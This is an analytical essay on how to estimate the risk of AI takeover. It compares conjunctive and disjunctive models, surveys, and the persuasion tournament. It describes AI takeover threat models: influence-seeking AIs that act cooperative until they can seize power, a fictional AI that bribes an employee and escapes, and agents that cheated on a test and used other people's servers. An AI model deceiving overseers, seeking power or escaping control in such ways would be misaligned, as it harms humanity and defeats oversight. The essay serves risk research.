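In 2022 Soares complained that people misread him as predicting an unlikely disaster, as if humanity would have to thread a needle to reach ruin. He meant that humanity would have to thread a needle to *avoid* it. He put ruin from misaligned AI above 90% within our lifetimes, and listed about sixteen things that need to go right, in three groups:

- The world has to allow some safe way of using advanced AI. A leading organisation has to know of it and have time to carry it out, and governments mustn't wreck the attempt.
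- Researchers have to solve alignment. They must see every lethal problem early enough to fix it, and do much of the work without an advanced AI to study.
- The organisations that build the AI have to care about alignment, tell real solutions from fake ones, heed warning signs and prevent leaks.

If the sixteen conditions were independent and each had an 86% chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold would be only 9%. Soares recognised that this argument could be accused of the multiple-stage fallacy in reverse. He granted that the conditions are correlated, because a civilisation competent enough to meet one is more likely to meet the others. Some can also replace others, as when a very good technical solution makes up for poor coordination.

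The chance that humanity is competent therefore limits how low the chance of survival can be. If there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent, and a competent humanity would meet all the conditions 80% of the time, the chance of survival is at least 8%, however many conditions Soares adds. His estimate depends mostly on how unlikely he thinks such competence is, and much less on how many conditions he lists. His main evidence that it is unlikely is how badly the American government handled COVID-19.

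A reader objected that Soares left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat humanity, and so treated that outcome as nearly certain. A defender answered that human intelligence is so limited that such an AI would beat us easily. That may be right, but the argument depends on this step, and it is the one many sceptics doubt most.

Soares's list is also not a list of routes to a fast takeover. He thinks safety very likely requires either that all the capable developers are cautious or that only one organisation can build such AI for several years. So a long lead helps humanity in his model, even though a single leading system is one of the five links. The difference is that a company with a three-year lead can stop and test its system, while a company whose AI pulled ahead last week has had no time to do so.

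Lifland made a related complaint about Carlsmith's report, that its framing makes readers picture one AI or one group of AIs and forget how many developers there may be. If ten developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the total risk is 40%. With fifty developers, it is 92%. Lifland would ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody, anywhere, will deploy an AI that disempowers people, rather than how likely a particular kind of catastrophe is. He compared this to how good players of strategy board games think about "win conditions", positions from which they are confident of winning.

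Carlsmith replied that estimating the chance of a good future would mean covering misuse, other disasters and much else outside his subject. But he agreed that a state in which no developer deploys such systems is necessary, and that his report could have emphasised this more. Lifland's own estimates were 30% for catastrophe through Carlsmith's six premises and about 35–40% for the wider question of any existential catastrophe involving AI.

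Having more developers makes the first step more likely, because a jump in capabilities could start at any of them. Their number matters less for a fast takeover, because most of them are far behind the leader when it happens.

### The same mistake in reverse

Generous estimates for many alternative routes can make anything look likely, just as cautious estimates for many required steps can make anything look improbable. One forum writer calls the first error a reverse multiple-stage fallacy. Suppose ten independent routes to disaster each have a true probability of 1%. The probability that at least one occurs is just under 10%. If someone gives each route 5%, which still sounds modest, that probability becomes 40%.

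The writer observes that people rarely do this calculation openly. They say "the case for X is disjunctive" and let the reader imagine a large total, so nobody can check the probabilities. The remedy is to ask for them. But according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, analysts of catastrophic AI risk usually handle uncertainty by describing several scenarios without explicit probabilities.

Small risks can add up across years as well as across routes. In the example from Harms, a 99% chance of surviving each year implies a 63% chance of ruin within a century. If the yearly chance of survival is 99.9%, the chance of ruin within the century falls to 10%. The estimate for the century therefore depends almost entirely on whether the yearly risk is 1% or 0.1%, and few people can tell by intuition which is right for a year like 2093. The yearly risk is also unlikely to stay constant, because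 a world that has lived safely with superintelligence for fifty years has probably found a lasting way to control it.

### Attempts at a complete list

A list of routes to takeover supports a total probability only if it includes every important route. Cappelen and colleagues instead try to list the ways humanity could survive: a technical barrier, a ban, alignment or oversight. They compare estimates from several hypothetical forecasters. Each percentage below is the chance that a safeguard works if the ones before it have failed.

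| Forecaster | Technical barrier | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Humanity destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |

The optimist's chance of destruction is 6,561 times lower than the pessimist's, although their estimates for each safeguard differ only ninefold. Cappelen and colleagues also consider a forecaster who gives each safeguard a 5% to 25% chance of working. They put the resulting risk at roughly 24% to 81%, but the lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75 to the fourth power is 0.32.

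They conclude that the risk is at least 5%. Suppose a technical barrier or a ban has at most an 80% chance of saving us. Keeping the total risk at or below 5% then requires at least a 75% chance that alignment or oversight works if the barrier or ban fails, and they think both face serious problems. They doubt that oversight can last, partly because safe systems encourage researchers to build more powerful ones, and partly because small risks add up over the thousands of years they consider. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 adds up to 26% over 3,000 years but only 1% over a century, so this accumulation gives little reason to expect a fast takeover in the next few decades.

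Cappelen and colleagues treat survival as disjunctive, meaning that one working safeguard is enough, while Soares treats it as conjunctive, meaning that every safeguard must work. With four independent safeguards that each have a 50% chance of working, the chance of survival is 94% if one is enough and 6% if all four must work. The two models conflict less than these figures suggest, because Cappelen and colleagues list different plans for surviving, while Soares mostly lists the parts of one plan, which is to build aligned AI and use it well. Each of Cappelen and colleagues' plans also has several parts. They write that a ban requires decision-makers to see the danger, judge it greater than the benefits and coordinate with one another. If each of the four plans needs three things, all independent and each with a 50% chance, then each plan has a one in eight chance of working, and all four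 fail 59% of the time.

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes the survival-story method as assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity and then looking for what might save it. Dung suggests using the resulting estimate as an upper bound on the risk, and an estimate based on a list of routes to disaster as a lower bound. Someone who gets 5% from the routes to disaster and 40% from the ways to survive can put the risk between those figures. If the lower bound were higher than the upper bound, at least one of the estimates would be wrong.

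In their reply to Dung, Cappelen and colleagues accept a world of many competing AIs as a fifth way to survive, and agree that their method gives an upper bound. They think the bound is close to the truth. They argue by analogy that if you list the obvious reasons a friend might miss your party, such as illness, a better party or a cancelled babysitter, you will seldom be far wrong about whether the friend comes. But people can list those reasons because they have often seen guests miss parties, and nobody has comparable experience of surviving superintelligence.

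Their reply also includes a simple model in which a single dominant AI is more dangerous than many AIs sharing power. If one AI controls everything and has an even chance of being aligned, humanity has an even chance of surviving. If many AIs share power and half are aligned, humanity may survive with about half the resources, provided the AIs bargain. The advantage of having many AIs shrinks if they fight, if the aligned ones are weaker, or if one hostile AI is enough to destroy humanity.

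*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) classifies scenarios in which AI helps cause human extinction by who intended the killing: nobody, a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. These five categories cover every case. A scenario that fits several goes into the first of them, so the categories don't overlap. Humanity must prevent all five kinds to survive.

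The paper covers only events that kill all or almost all humans, which it sorts into five categories without giving probabilities. Four of the categories don't need an AI that intends to kill. In the unintentional scenario, for example, robots gain legal rights, dominate the economy and make farming unprofitable, so people starve. In the scenario for the fifth category, where an AI does intend to kill, a social media AI bribes and frightens an employee into copying a more general system, and the two AIs announce that they control the internet. A world war follows. The AIs exterminate the survivors only much later, once they no longer need human workers.

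A fast takeover doesn't fit neatly into any category on this list. A takeover that left people alive would fall outside the list, and one in which an AI tricked a state into starting a war would count under states. The list is complete as a matter of logic, but that doesn't help anyone estimate how likely each category is.

### Takeover as a small target

A computational physicist has argued on a forum that takeover is a narrow target, because an AI would have to be both willing and *able* to defeat humanity. Most possible minds, including all eight billion human ones, are not able to, the physicist says. The post also answers the common argument that safe AIs are hard to get because most possible AIs would want to harm us. The physicist replies that developers don't pick AIs at random but select hard for the behaviour they want.

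The physicist gives several reasons to think this second target is small. All complex software has bugs, and developers mainly fix the ones that affect the intended job. Flaws that would hinder world conquest could therefore go unfixed, much as Bobby Fischer could believe conspiracy theories without his chess suffering. Plans for conquest would also involve steps that the AI couldn't work out exactly by thinking alone, so it would have to experiment, which takes time and risks discovery. Meanwhile, rival AIs would be trying to take over first. On this view, most hostile AIs would attack too early and fail, which would give people a warning.

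The desperate AIs Sotala describes attack early for the same reason. He counts such attacks as one more way for things to go badly, while the physicist counts them as protection. Both can be right, since a failed attack could kill millions and still make a later takeover harder.

One reader answered that companies want AIs that can plan strategically, persuade people, break into and defend computers, and run large organisations. An AI trained to do these things has had much of the training it would need to seize power. The physicist also expected AGI to be decades away and thought that teams of specialised AIs would outperform general ones. General-purpose models have since become much stronger across many fields, which weakens this part of the physicist's case. The need for experiments and the presence of rivals are better reasons for doubt.

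Another reader objected that if one AI fails to take over, people will build a more capable one. If each attempt had an independent 0.1% chance of success, there would be a 63% chance that at least one in a thousand succeeded. The physicist replied that each failure teaches people to defend themselves. If every failed attempt halved the next one's chance, the total chance of a takeover would be at most 0.2%, however many attempts there were. So the disagreement is largely about whether defences improve faster than AI does. A sudden jump in AI capability favours the attacker, because a much more capable AI arrives before people have learned from many failures.

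### One link worked both ways

Suppose an AI has ten possible plans for seizing power, and each plan has four necessary steps, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Any given plan then has about a 6% chance of working. If the plans are also independent of each other, there is about a 48% chance that at least one of them would work if tried.

Which figure is right depends on what the AI knows and how often it can try. Its chance is 48% if it can tell in advance which plan will work, or if it can fail unnoticed and try again. The chance falls to 6% if it has to choose blindly and people shut it down after one failure. A real AI would probably be somewhere in between, since it could judge some steps well and would have to guess at others. We therefore can't tell how likely the AI is to succeed just from the number of plans people can think of.

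The plans may also share a step, such as staying hidden during the preparations. If that step has a 50% chance of success and each plan needs three more, the chance that at least one plan would work falls to 37%. It can't rise above 50% however many plans there are. Defenders gain most from making a step that all the plans share harder to complete, because otherwise they have to block each plan separately.

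An estimator can test each item on the list by asking whether the outcome could still happen if that item failed. If not, the item is a required step, and its probability is multiplied by the others. Otherwise, it is one of several alternatives. In a fast takeover, the alternatives are different ways a single required step could happen. Several things could cause the jump, and several plans could achieve the decisive move, but all five steps are still required.

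## How much of the risk comes from fast takeover?

Two people can both put the risk from misaligned AI at 20% and expect very different disasters. One may have a sudden seizure of power in mind, and the other a slow loss of influence over decades. Fast takeover's share of the risk is

share = P(fast takeover) / P(any catastrophe caused by misaligned AI)

Fast takeover's share of the risk is its probability divided by the total probability of AI takeover, which also includes gradual takeovers and takeovers by many AIs at once. If fast takeover has a 3% chance and the total is 12%, its share is 25%.

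The share can fall while the danger grows. In this made-up example, someone revises their estimates after reading about routes they hadn't considered:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Fast takeover | 6% | 8% |
| Other catastrophes from misaligned AI | 4% | 24% |
| Total | 10% | 32% |
| Fast takeover's share | 60% | 25% |

This person now thinks a fast takeover is a third more likely than before, yet its share has dropped by more than half.

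### The gradual routes

Christiano described two of the best-known alternatives in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure would probably not look like a fast takeover.

His first scenario starts from the gap between what people want and what they can measure. For example, an AI can learn by trial and error to reduce *reported* crime, which it could do by hiding crimes. As AIs do more of the work of companies and governments, they get better at hitting such targets, and people's judgement about what they want has less influence. Many people get richer for a while, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

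The second scenario concerns AIs that seek influence. Such an AI has a reason to do well in training, because doing well gets it deployed, so training may favour it by accident. It makes itself useful for as long as cooperation benefits it. Eventually society relies so heavily on automated systems that it couldn't recover if many of them failed at once. A war or a serious cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, and the AIs would have more to gain from the aftermath than from cooperating. AIs could also take control without bloodshed, with generals discovering that their automated forces no longer obey them.

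This second scenario ends suddenly after years of gradual change. Christiano added that he would expect something closer to a fast takeover if takeoff were fast enough, because AI would have less time to spread through society first.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe how people could lose power without any AI having to seek it. They argue that economies and governments serve people largely because they need people's work. Labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century. If AI does most of the work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens, and automated police and soldiers make revolt less of a threat. Fixing one of these problems can worsen another. For example, if the state supports everyone who has lost their income, they come to depend on a state that no longer needs their taxes.

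Each AI on this route may do exactly what its operator asks, so it isn't clear that the route belongs in the fraction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a forum post, guesses that scenarios in which developers solve alignment and all humans still lose power are a tenth as likely as either a catastrophe from misalignment or an extreme concentration of power among a few people. People would still own the capital that earns the income, and could tax whatever the AIs earned. The few dozen people in charge of the leading states and companies would also have truthful AI advisers to warn them if they were heading for ruin. These are good reasons to think that some people would keep control, though most people might not.

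Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts like this one show society sliding towards catastrophe almost unopposed because they include the feedback that makes things worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the decline. He thinks people's expectations about AI could provoke major conflict before the most advanced systems arrive, and a gradual path might then reverse or end abruptly. If resistance makes gradual disempowerment less likely, fast takeover makes up a larger share of the total risk, even though its own probability hasn't changed.

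### What researchers said in 2020

The most direct evidence on the split is an old survey. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, wrote to 135 researchers at AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 of them (56%) replied. The survey asked them to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of these scenarios was to be the cause:

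- *Superintelligence:* a single AI with hostile goals "quickly becomes sufficiently capable for complete world domination", and the future contains very little of what we value.
- *Christiano's second scenario:* several influence-seeking AIs cause extinction or a permanent loss of all human influence.
- *Christiano's first scenario:* AIs pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some of their influence.
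- *War:* developments in AI worsen a war between humans, which causes the catastrophe.
- *Misuse:* people deliberately use AI to cause it.

People could also give a probability for "other" scenarios. They rated the first scenario, which is close to a fast takeover, no more likely than the other four. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five and 20% for "other". The means were higher, at 15–18% for each of the five and 25% for "other", because some people gave very high answers.

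The averages were similar, but the researchers disagreed a great deal. The middle half of the answers for the superintelligence scenario ran from 5% to 20%, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. The researchers also had little confidence in their own answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (completely uncertain) to 6 (completely certain).

These are shares of *all* existential catastrophe from AI, including war and misuse. We can estimate the superintelligence scenario's share of the risk from misaligned AI by comparing only the first three scenarios. Their means all lie between 15% and 18%, so the superintelligence scenario's share is between 15/(15 + 18 + 18) = 29% and 18/(18 + 15 + 15) = 38%. It would be lower if some of the "other" catastrophes also came from misaligned AI.

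The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for the superintelligence scenario since they entered the field. Clarke and colleagues warn that these respondents may have come to think it more likely that some other catastrophe would happen first, rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff.

All of this is opinion from 2020, and no later survey seems to have asked researchers to divide the risk the same way.

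### Later estimates

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) summarises interviews with people in the field. The most common story was takeover by unaligned AI, but some interviewees rejected its assumptions and stressed inequality, failing institutions or gradual disempowerment. The summary doesn't include figures for how many held each view.

In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch put the chance of human extinction from AI at 85%. He attributed 35 percentage points of this to losing control of one of the first few AGI systems, and the other 50 to a slower process in which automated industries no longer depend on people and eventually use up or pollute what people need to live. He expected the last humans to die between 2040 and 2050 in most of these slower cases.

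Early loss of control therefore makes up 35/85, or 41%, of Critch's total. Fast takeover's share should be lower, because humans could also lose control early without a sudden jump or a single leading system. But the 50 points Critch gives the slower route include AIs that obey people who don't mind if humanity dies out. If obedient AIs accounted for half of those 50 points, misaligned AI would account for 60 points overall, and early loss of control would make up 58% of those 60.

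In the discussion under his post, Critch explained that he avoids double counting by including extinction through automated industry in the 35% if an early loss of control leads to it. One reader doubted that the slower route should have such a high probability, since technology advanced enough to make people economically useless would probably offer quicker ways to kill them.

In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, by which he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values. His case rests mainly on gradual disempowerment, which he thinks could happen even if developers solve alignment, but he didn't break the figure down by route.

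### Where to draw the line

People can agree completely about what might happen and still report different shares. Imagine 100 equally likely futures in which misaligned AI ends human control:

- In 15, one system seizes power within weeks of a sudden jump.
- In 10, one system does so after a rise that takes two years.
- In 30, many AIs gain influence for years and then seize power within days.
- In 45, nobody can point to a seizure at all.

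Fast takeover accounts for 15% of the risk under the definition used here. The share rises to 25% if a takeover that lasts two years counts as fast, and to 55% if only the way the takeover ends matters. The 2020 survey used the word "quickly" without specifying a length of time, so respondents may have interpreted it differently. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the scenarios overlapped and said the results should be treated only as "signposts".

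Fast takeover's share of the risk also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay comfortable but lose their influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to afford food and land. Excluding relative disempowerment makes the total risk smaller and fast takeover's share of it larger.

### Barak's scenarios

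*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Barak, 2026) compares a wider set of routes by which the arrival of AGI could go very badly for the United States or for humanity. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, considers five families of routes: misuse, loss of control to misaligned AI, concentration of power among a few people, a shift of world power towards authoritarian countries, and a "hot mess" in which many smaller problems combine.

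Barak thinks a hot mess is the most likely of these if things go badly. In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, and an AI-assisted terrorist attack leads the government to restrict new models. The United States and China then develop AI in secret until one of them believes it has a temporary lead and strikes first.

Barak gives no percentages. He ranks a hot mess as more likely than loss of control, but that would limit loss of control to less than half of the bad outcomes only if the five families were separate. He says they overlap, and a hot mess can include some of each. A hot mess may also involve no misaligned AI at all, so we can't use his ranking to work out how much of the risk from misalignment comes from fast takeover.

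Barak finds the loss-of-control scenario in *AI 2027* much more realistic than the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, because it relies less on a sudden jump. In the book, an AI called Sable escapes and releases a virus so that people will give it resources in the hope of a cure. In *AI 2027*, each AI helps to build and align the next until one deliberately misaligns its successor. This could still count as a fast takeover if the chain of successors took only a few months.

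He considers even *AI 2027* fairly unlikely, because today's models show what he calls bounded misalignment. They may cheat at a task or break rules to finish it, but they don't secretly pursue some unrelated goal. A second AI can therefore monitor the first without much risk of the two conspiring. The Hugging Face incident fits this description, since the agents were trying to get the answers to a test they had been set. It also shows how much harm bounded misalignment can do, and that agents working on the same task can coordinate in ways their developer didn't intend.

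Barak expects misalignment either to grow or to shrink as AIs help build their successors, and he is optimistic that developers can make it shrink. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* similarly argues that AIs will either be aligned enough to help finish the work of alignment or misaligned enough to sabotage it, though it allows that something in between might last. If mild misalignment doesn't last, the gradual routes that need years of it become less likely, and more of the remaining risk comes from AIs that actively seek power.

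### What the split decides

Some measures work against only one kind of route. An automatic shutdown that stops an AI from escaping could prevent a fast takeover, but it would do nothing about companies that willingly hand their decisions to AI. Kulveit and colleagues suggest taxing AI revenue and requiring humans to make critical decisions. Those policies might preserve people's influence over decades, but they wouldn't stop a system that seized power in two weeks. Critch proposes a ban on fully automated AI research for the early danger and support for industries that serve people, such as healthcare, for the later one.

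The shares are an imperfect guide to how to divide spending, because the two risks come one after the other. *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* describes two phases, in which humanity must first survive the arrival of powerful AI and then keep control in a world full of it. On Critch's figures, 65% of futures get through the first phase and 50% of all futures are lost in the second, which is a 77% risk for those that reach it. If a ban prevented every early loss of control, and the futures it saved then faced the same 77% risk, the total risk would fall only from 85% to 77%. Preventing only the slower route would cut it to 35%.

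How much a measure reduces a risk can matter more than that risk's share of the total. Suppose fast takeover has a 5% chance and the gradual routes 15%. A programme that halves the risk of fast takeover lowers the total by about 2 percentage points, after allowing for futures that avoid fast takeover but fail later. A programme that cuts the gradual risk by a tenth lowers the total by 1.5 points. If both cost the same, the first is better, although fast takeover is only a quarter of the risk. When a reader tried to rank whole fields of research using the 2020 survey, Clarke replied that comparing specific plans was more useful, partly because one measure can help against several scenarios. For example, better cooperation might make both war and misalignment less likely.

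A measure can also reduce one danger while increasing another. Restricting the best models to governments and a few trusted companies makes misuse harder, but Barak warns that it concentrates power and that failures in closed settings are more likely to go unnoticed. He prefers wide access with strong monitoring. Although his employer makes its money from wide access, his point about unnoticed failures applies directly to a fast takeover that begins inside a company.

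*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues for leaving most work on the gradual routes until later, because people will understand those problems better once they appear and will have capable AI to help. With a sudden takeover, it may be too late to act by the time anyone sees the danger. Kulveit and colleagues fear that gradual disempowerment would weaken the institutions people would use to correct it. Their proposal to start measuring AI's share of the economy separately from labour's and capital's is inexpensive and would be useful either way, since it would let people see their influence shrinking while they still have enough of it to respond.

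## Which premise do the disputants really disagree about?

Estimates of the risk from AI can differ by a factor of a hundred or more, and the totals don't show why. Since 2008, people on opposite sides of the debate have tried several times to find the crux, the question whose answer would change someone's conclusion. Five of these attempts are relevant to fast takeover.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 to 2011

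Hanson and Yudkowsky debated in blog posts in late 2008 and in person in 2011. They disagreed about whether one AI could improve itself fast enough to outgrow the rest of the world, or whether growth would spread across the whole economy.

Hanson asked why a self-improving AI should be more believable than UberTool, an imaginary company that asks investors to fund a set of tools that improve one another. UberTool plans to keep the improvements to itself until it can suddenly dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. Tools have always helped people improve other tools, but he counted no more than three occasions in history when such a loop had substantially changed the world's growth rate.

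Yudkowsky's answer, like his bond analogy, relied on people being unable to rewrite their own brains, whereas an AI that found a better way to store memories could install it in itself. He accepted that such self-improvement can stall. Eurisko, an early program that revised its own rules of thumb, soon stopped finding useful changes.

Hanson and Yudkowsky came closest to finding the premise they disagreed about when they discussed Hanson's list of factors that decide how far the best competitor gets ahead. Yudkowsky stressed the speed at which a competitor's output feeds back into its own improvement. Hanson wasn't sure he understood this factor, and didn't see why AIs would build on past success more than human teams of toolmakers do. They also disagreed about how to settle the question. Hanson trusted concepts that economists had tested on many past innovations, while Yudkowsky thought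 the past was a poor guide to a feedback loop that had never existed before.

Hanson had not changed his mind by 2016. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes a passage that compares the scenario to a "super-villain comic book plot" and gives fifteen numbered reasons to doubt it:

- **Design (1–4).** In sixty years of AI research, the overall architecture of a system had mattered only modestly. New architectures were becoming rarer, and better algorithms seemed to follow better hardware. Brains resemble cities and economies, in which a mass of capable detail matters more than the overall plan.
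- **Minds (5–11).** Human brains differ only modestly from those of other primates. At first the difference brought faster innovation, not better performance, and humans seem to have won mainly by sharing culture. People are bad at most mental tasks that their ancestors didn't need. Many separate modules contribute to each task, which could explain why people's test scores correlate. Many human biases are useful adaptations, and very smart AI will probably have biases too.
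- **Research (12–15).** Society doesn't vastly underfund research. Most economic progress doesn't come from basic research, and most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses. Intelligence isn't vastly more productive in research than in other work.

A reader complained that the studies Hanson cited were much weaker than his assertions, and Muehlhauser agreed. The passage also argues against a scenario in which a small team with tiny resources makes a secret breakthrough. Today's AI companies have enormous stocks of chips, and their AIs already do part of the research, so the doubts about lone geniuses matter less now. The point about detail has held up better, because AIs may have to discover much of that detail through slow experiments. All fifteen reasons concern the sudden jump and the single leading system, not the AI's goals or people's response.

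### Yudkowsky and Christiano look for a bet

In late 2021 MIRI published a series of written conversations in which Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a bet that would separate their views. Both took misaligned AI very seriously, but Yudkowsky doubted Christiano's view that AI would transform the economy before it became overwhelmingly powerful. They had trouble finding a bet because they expected much the same events for the next few years.

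Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so Yudkowsky won.

The result is only weak evidence about takeoff. If we trusted Christiano and Yudkowsky equally beforehand, and treat their estimates as exactly 8% and 16%, we would now put 67% on Yudkowsky being the better guide. If AI had missed the gold medal, we would have put 52% on Christiano. The bet also tested how fast AI would improve at mathematics, and fast improvement doesn't require a break in the trend. For the same reason, Christiano's 2026 estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year doesn't show that he now expects a discontinuity.

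### Eight weeks of organised disagreement

In a 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much, perhaps because they hardly argued. Damien Laird, a participant, wrote afterwards that team members seemed to post fewer comments and messages as the months passed. Another participant, Peter McCluskey, admitted that he had been "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022".

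Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* by bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other specialists, many recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. They debated on a forum, and every two weeks each person had a video call with someone from the other side, where both had to summarise the other's view.

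The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. That meant either extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

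Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. The arguments may not be the reason, because three of the six cited how seriously governments and the public had begun to take AI that spring. One had moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell short of it. The estimates exclude takeovers that leave most people alive, so they can't be used as the probability of a fast takeover.

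By the end, each group could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms the other group used, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap that remained.

### How the project scored a crux

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, nearly all of them questions whose answers would be known by 2030. The participants made ten-minute forecasts on 33 of them and spent about an hour on each of four. For each question, they estimated the chance that the answer would be yes and the chance of catastrophe if it was. The researchers calculated the chance of catastrophe if the answer was no.

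Suppose that Alice puts catastrophe at 20%. She gives a question a 35% chance of a yes, and after a yes she would put catastrophe at 28%. After a no, she must put it at

(0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65 = 15.7%

or her numbers would contradict one another. The question's score, its "value of information", is the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average. A standard measure of the uncertainty in a probability p is

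H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

which is zero at 0% and 100% and highest at 50%. For Alice, the score is

H(20%) − [0.35 × H(28%) + 0.65 × H(15.7%)]

or about 2% of the uncertainty she started with. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe happens would score 100%.

These questions scored best with one group or the other:

| By 2030 | Chance of yes: concerned | Chance of yes: sceptics | Uncertainty removed: concerned | Uncertainty removed: sceptics |
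|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 2.4% | 0% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.0% | 0% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 5% | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| Superforecasters are over 90% sure that technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100 | 40% | 20% | 0% | 0.5% |

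For each group, the best question was whether people like its own members would change their minds. Several popular questions had no value for the median member of either group, including whether American growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require tests before companies deploy AI.

### How much of the gap could one answer close?

Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much learning the answer to each question would narrow the gap between pairs of opponents. The question about evaluators' findings did best. For a typical pair, a sceptic at 0.2% and a concerned participant at 22.9%, the gap is 22.7 percentage points. It would grow to about 30 points after a yes and shrink to about 19 after a no. Because a no is much more likely, the pair should expect the gap to shrink by about one point, or 5%.

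Most of that convergence would come from the concerned participant becoming less worried if the danger did not appear. A yes would raise the median sceptic's estimate tenfold, but only from 0.1% to 1%. The question about alignment researchers would, in expectation, *widen* the gap for its typical pair by about 10%, because most sceptics would ignore the answer.

These figures are less reliable than they look. When the concerned participants had ten minutes to estimate the risk if AI killed large and growing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030, their median estimate was 37%. When they had an hour for a similar question, it was 17%, which is lower than their starting figure. Some of them may have reasoned that the world would respond to such disasters, but if the same kind of event can raise people's estimates after brief thought and lower them after longer thought, their answers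 are a poor guide to their reasons.

A low score also doesn't prove that the groups disagree about something deeper. Someone who puts catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that to 1%, so sceptics were bound to expect small changes. The questions had to be answerable by 2030, which ruled out direct tests of what a superintelligence would want or could do. The researchers scored each question separately, so nobody knows how much several surprises together would narrow the gap.

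### What the groups still disagreed about

Both groups thought AI would probably surpass people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The median probability was 90% among sceptics and 88% among the concerned. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this by 2450. The sceptics expected that a long tail of tasks would still need people, that robotics would progress slowly, and that companies and governments would take time to adopt what AI could do.

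The gap was much smaller for a wider set of bad outcomes, which included AI halving the population or making people's lives miserable:

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians, so the columns needn't add up to 100%.)

Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups differed on four things: how soon AI would far surpass people in every relevant field, how often AIs would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would stay difficult, and how well society would respond. The last three correspond roughly to misaligned goals, the decisive move and the failed response, and none of the four corresponds to a single leading system. The disagreement over timing overlaps with the sudden jump, because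 both groups expected powerful AI this century but disagreed about how long it would then take to dominate.

The groups also reasoned differently. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. The concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out after humans arrived. One of them said that sceptics multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for extinction and get a low number, while the concerned do the same for the steps needed for *survival*. This is again the disagreement over conjunctive and disjunctive risks, and more facts about AI wouldn't settle it by themselves.

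Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about what the stalemate meant. One thought the concerned group used more theory because there were no precedents to cite. Another replied that an argument that can't persuade people with excellent forecasting records probably isn't good enough. The tournament's early results weaken that reply. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

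### Have events answered any of the cruxes?

The question about evaluators' findings stays open until the end of 2030. The Hugging Face incident doesn't settle it, because OpenAI's agents used other people's servers but did not avoid being shut down. Events seem to have answered two of the less important questions.

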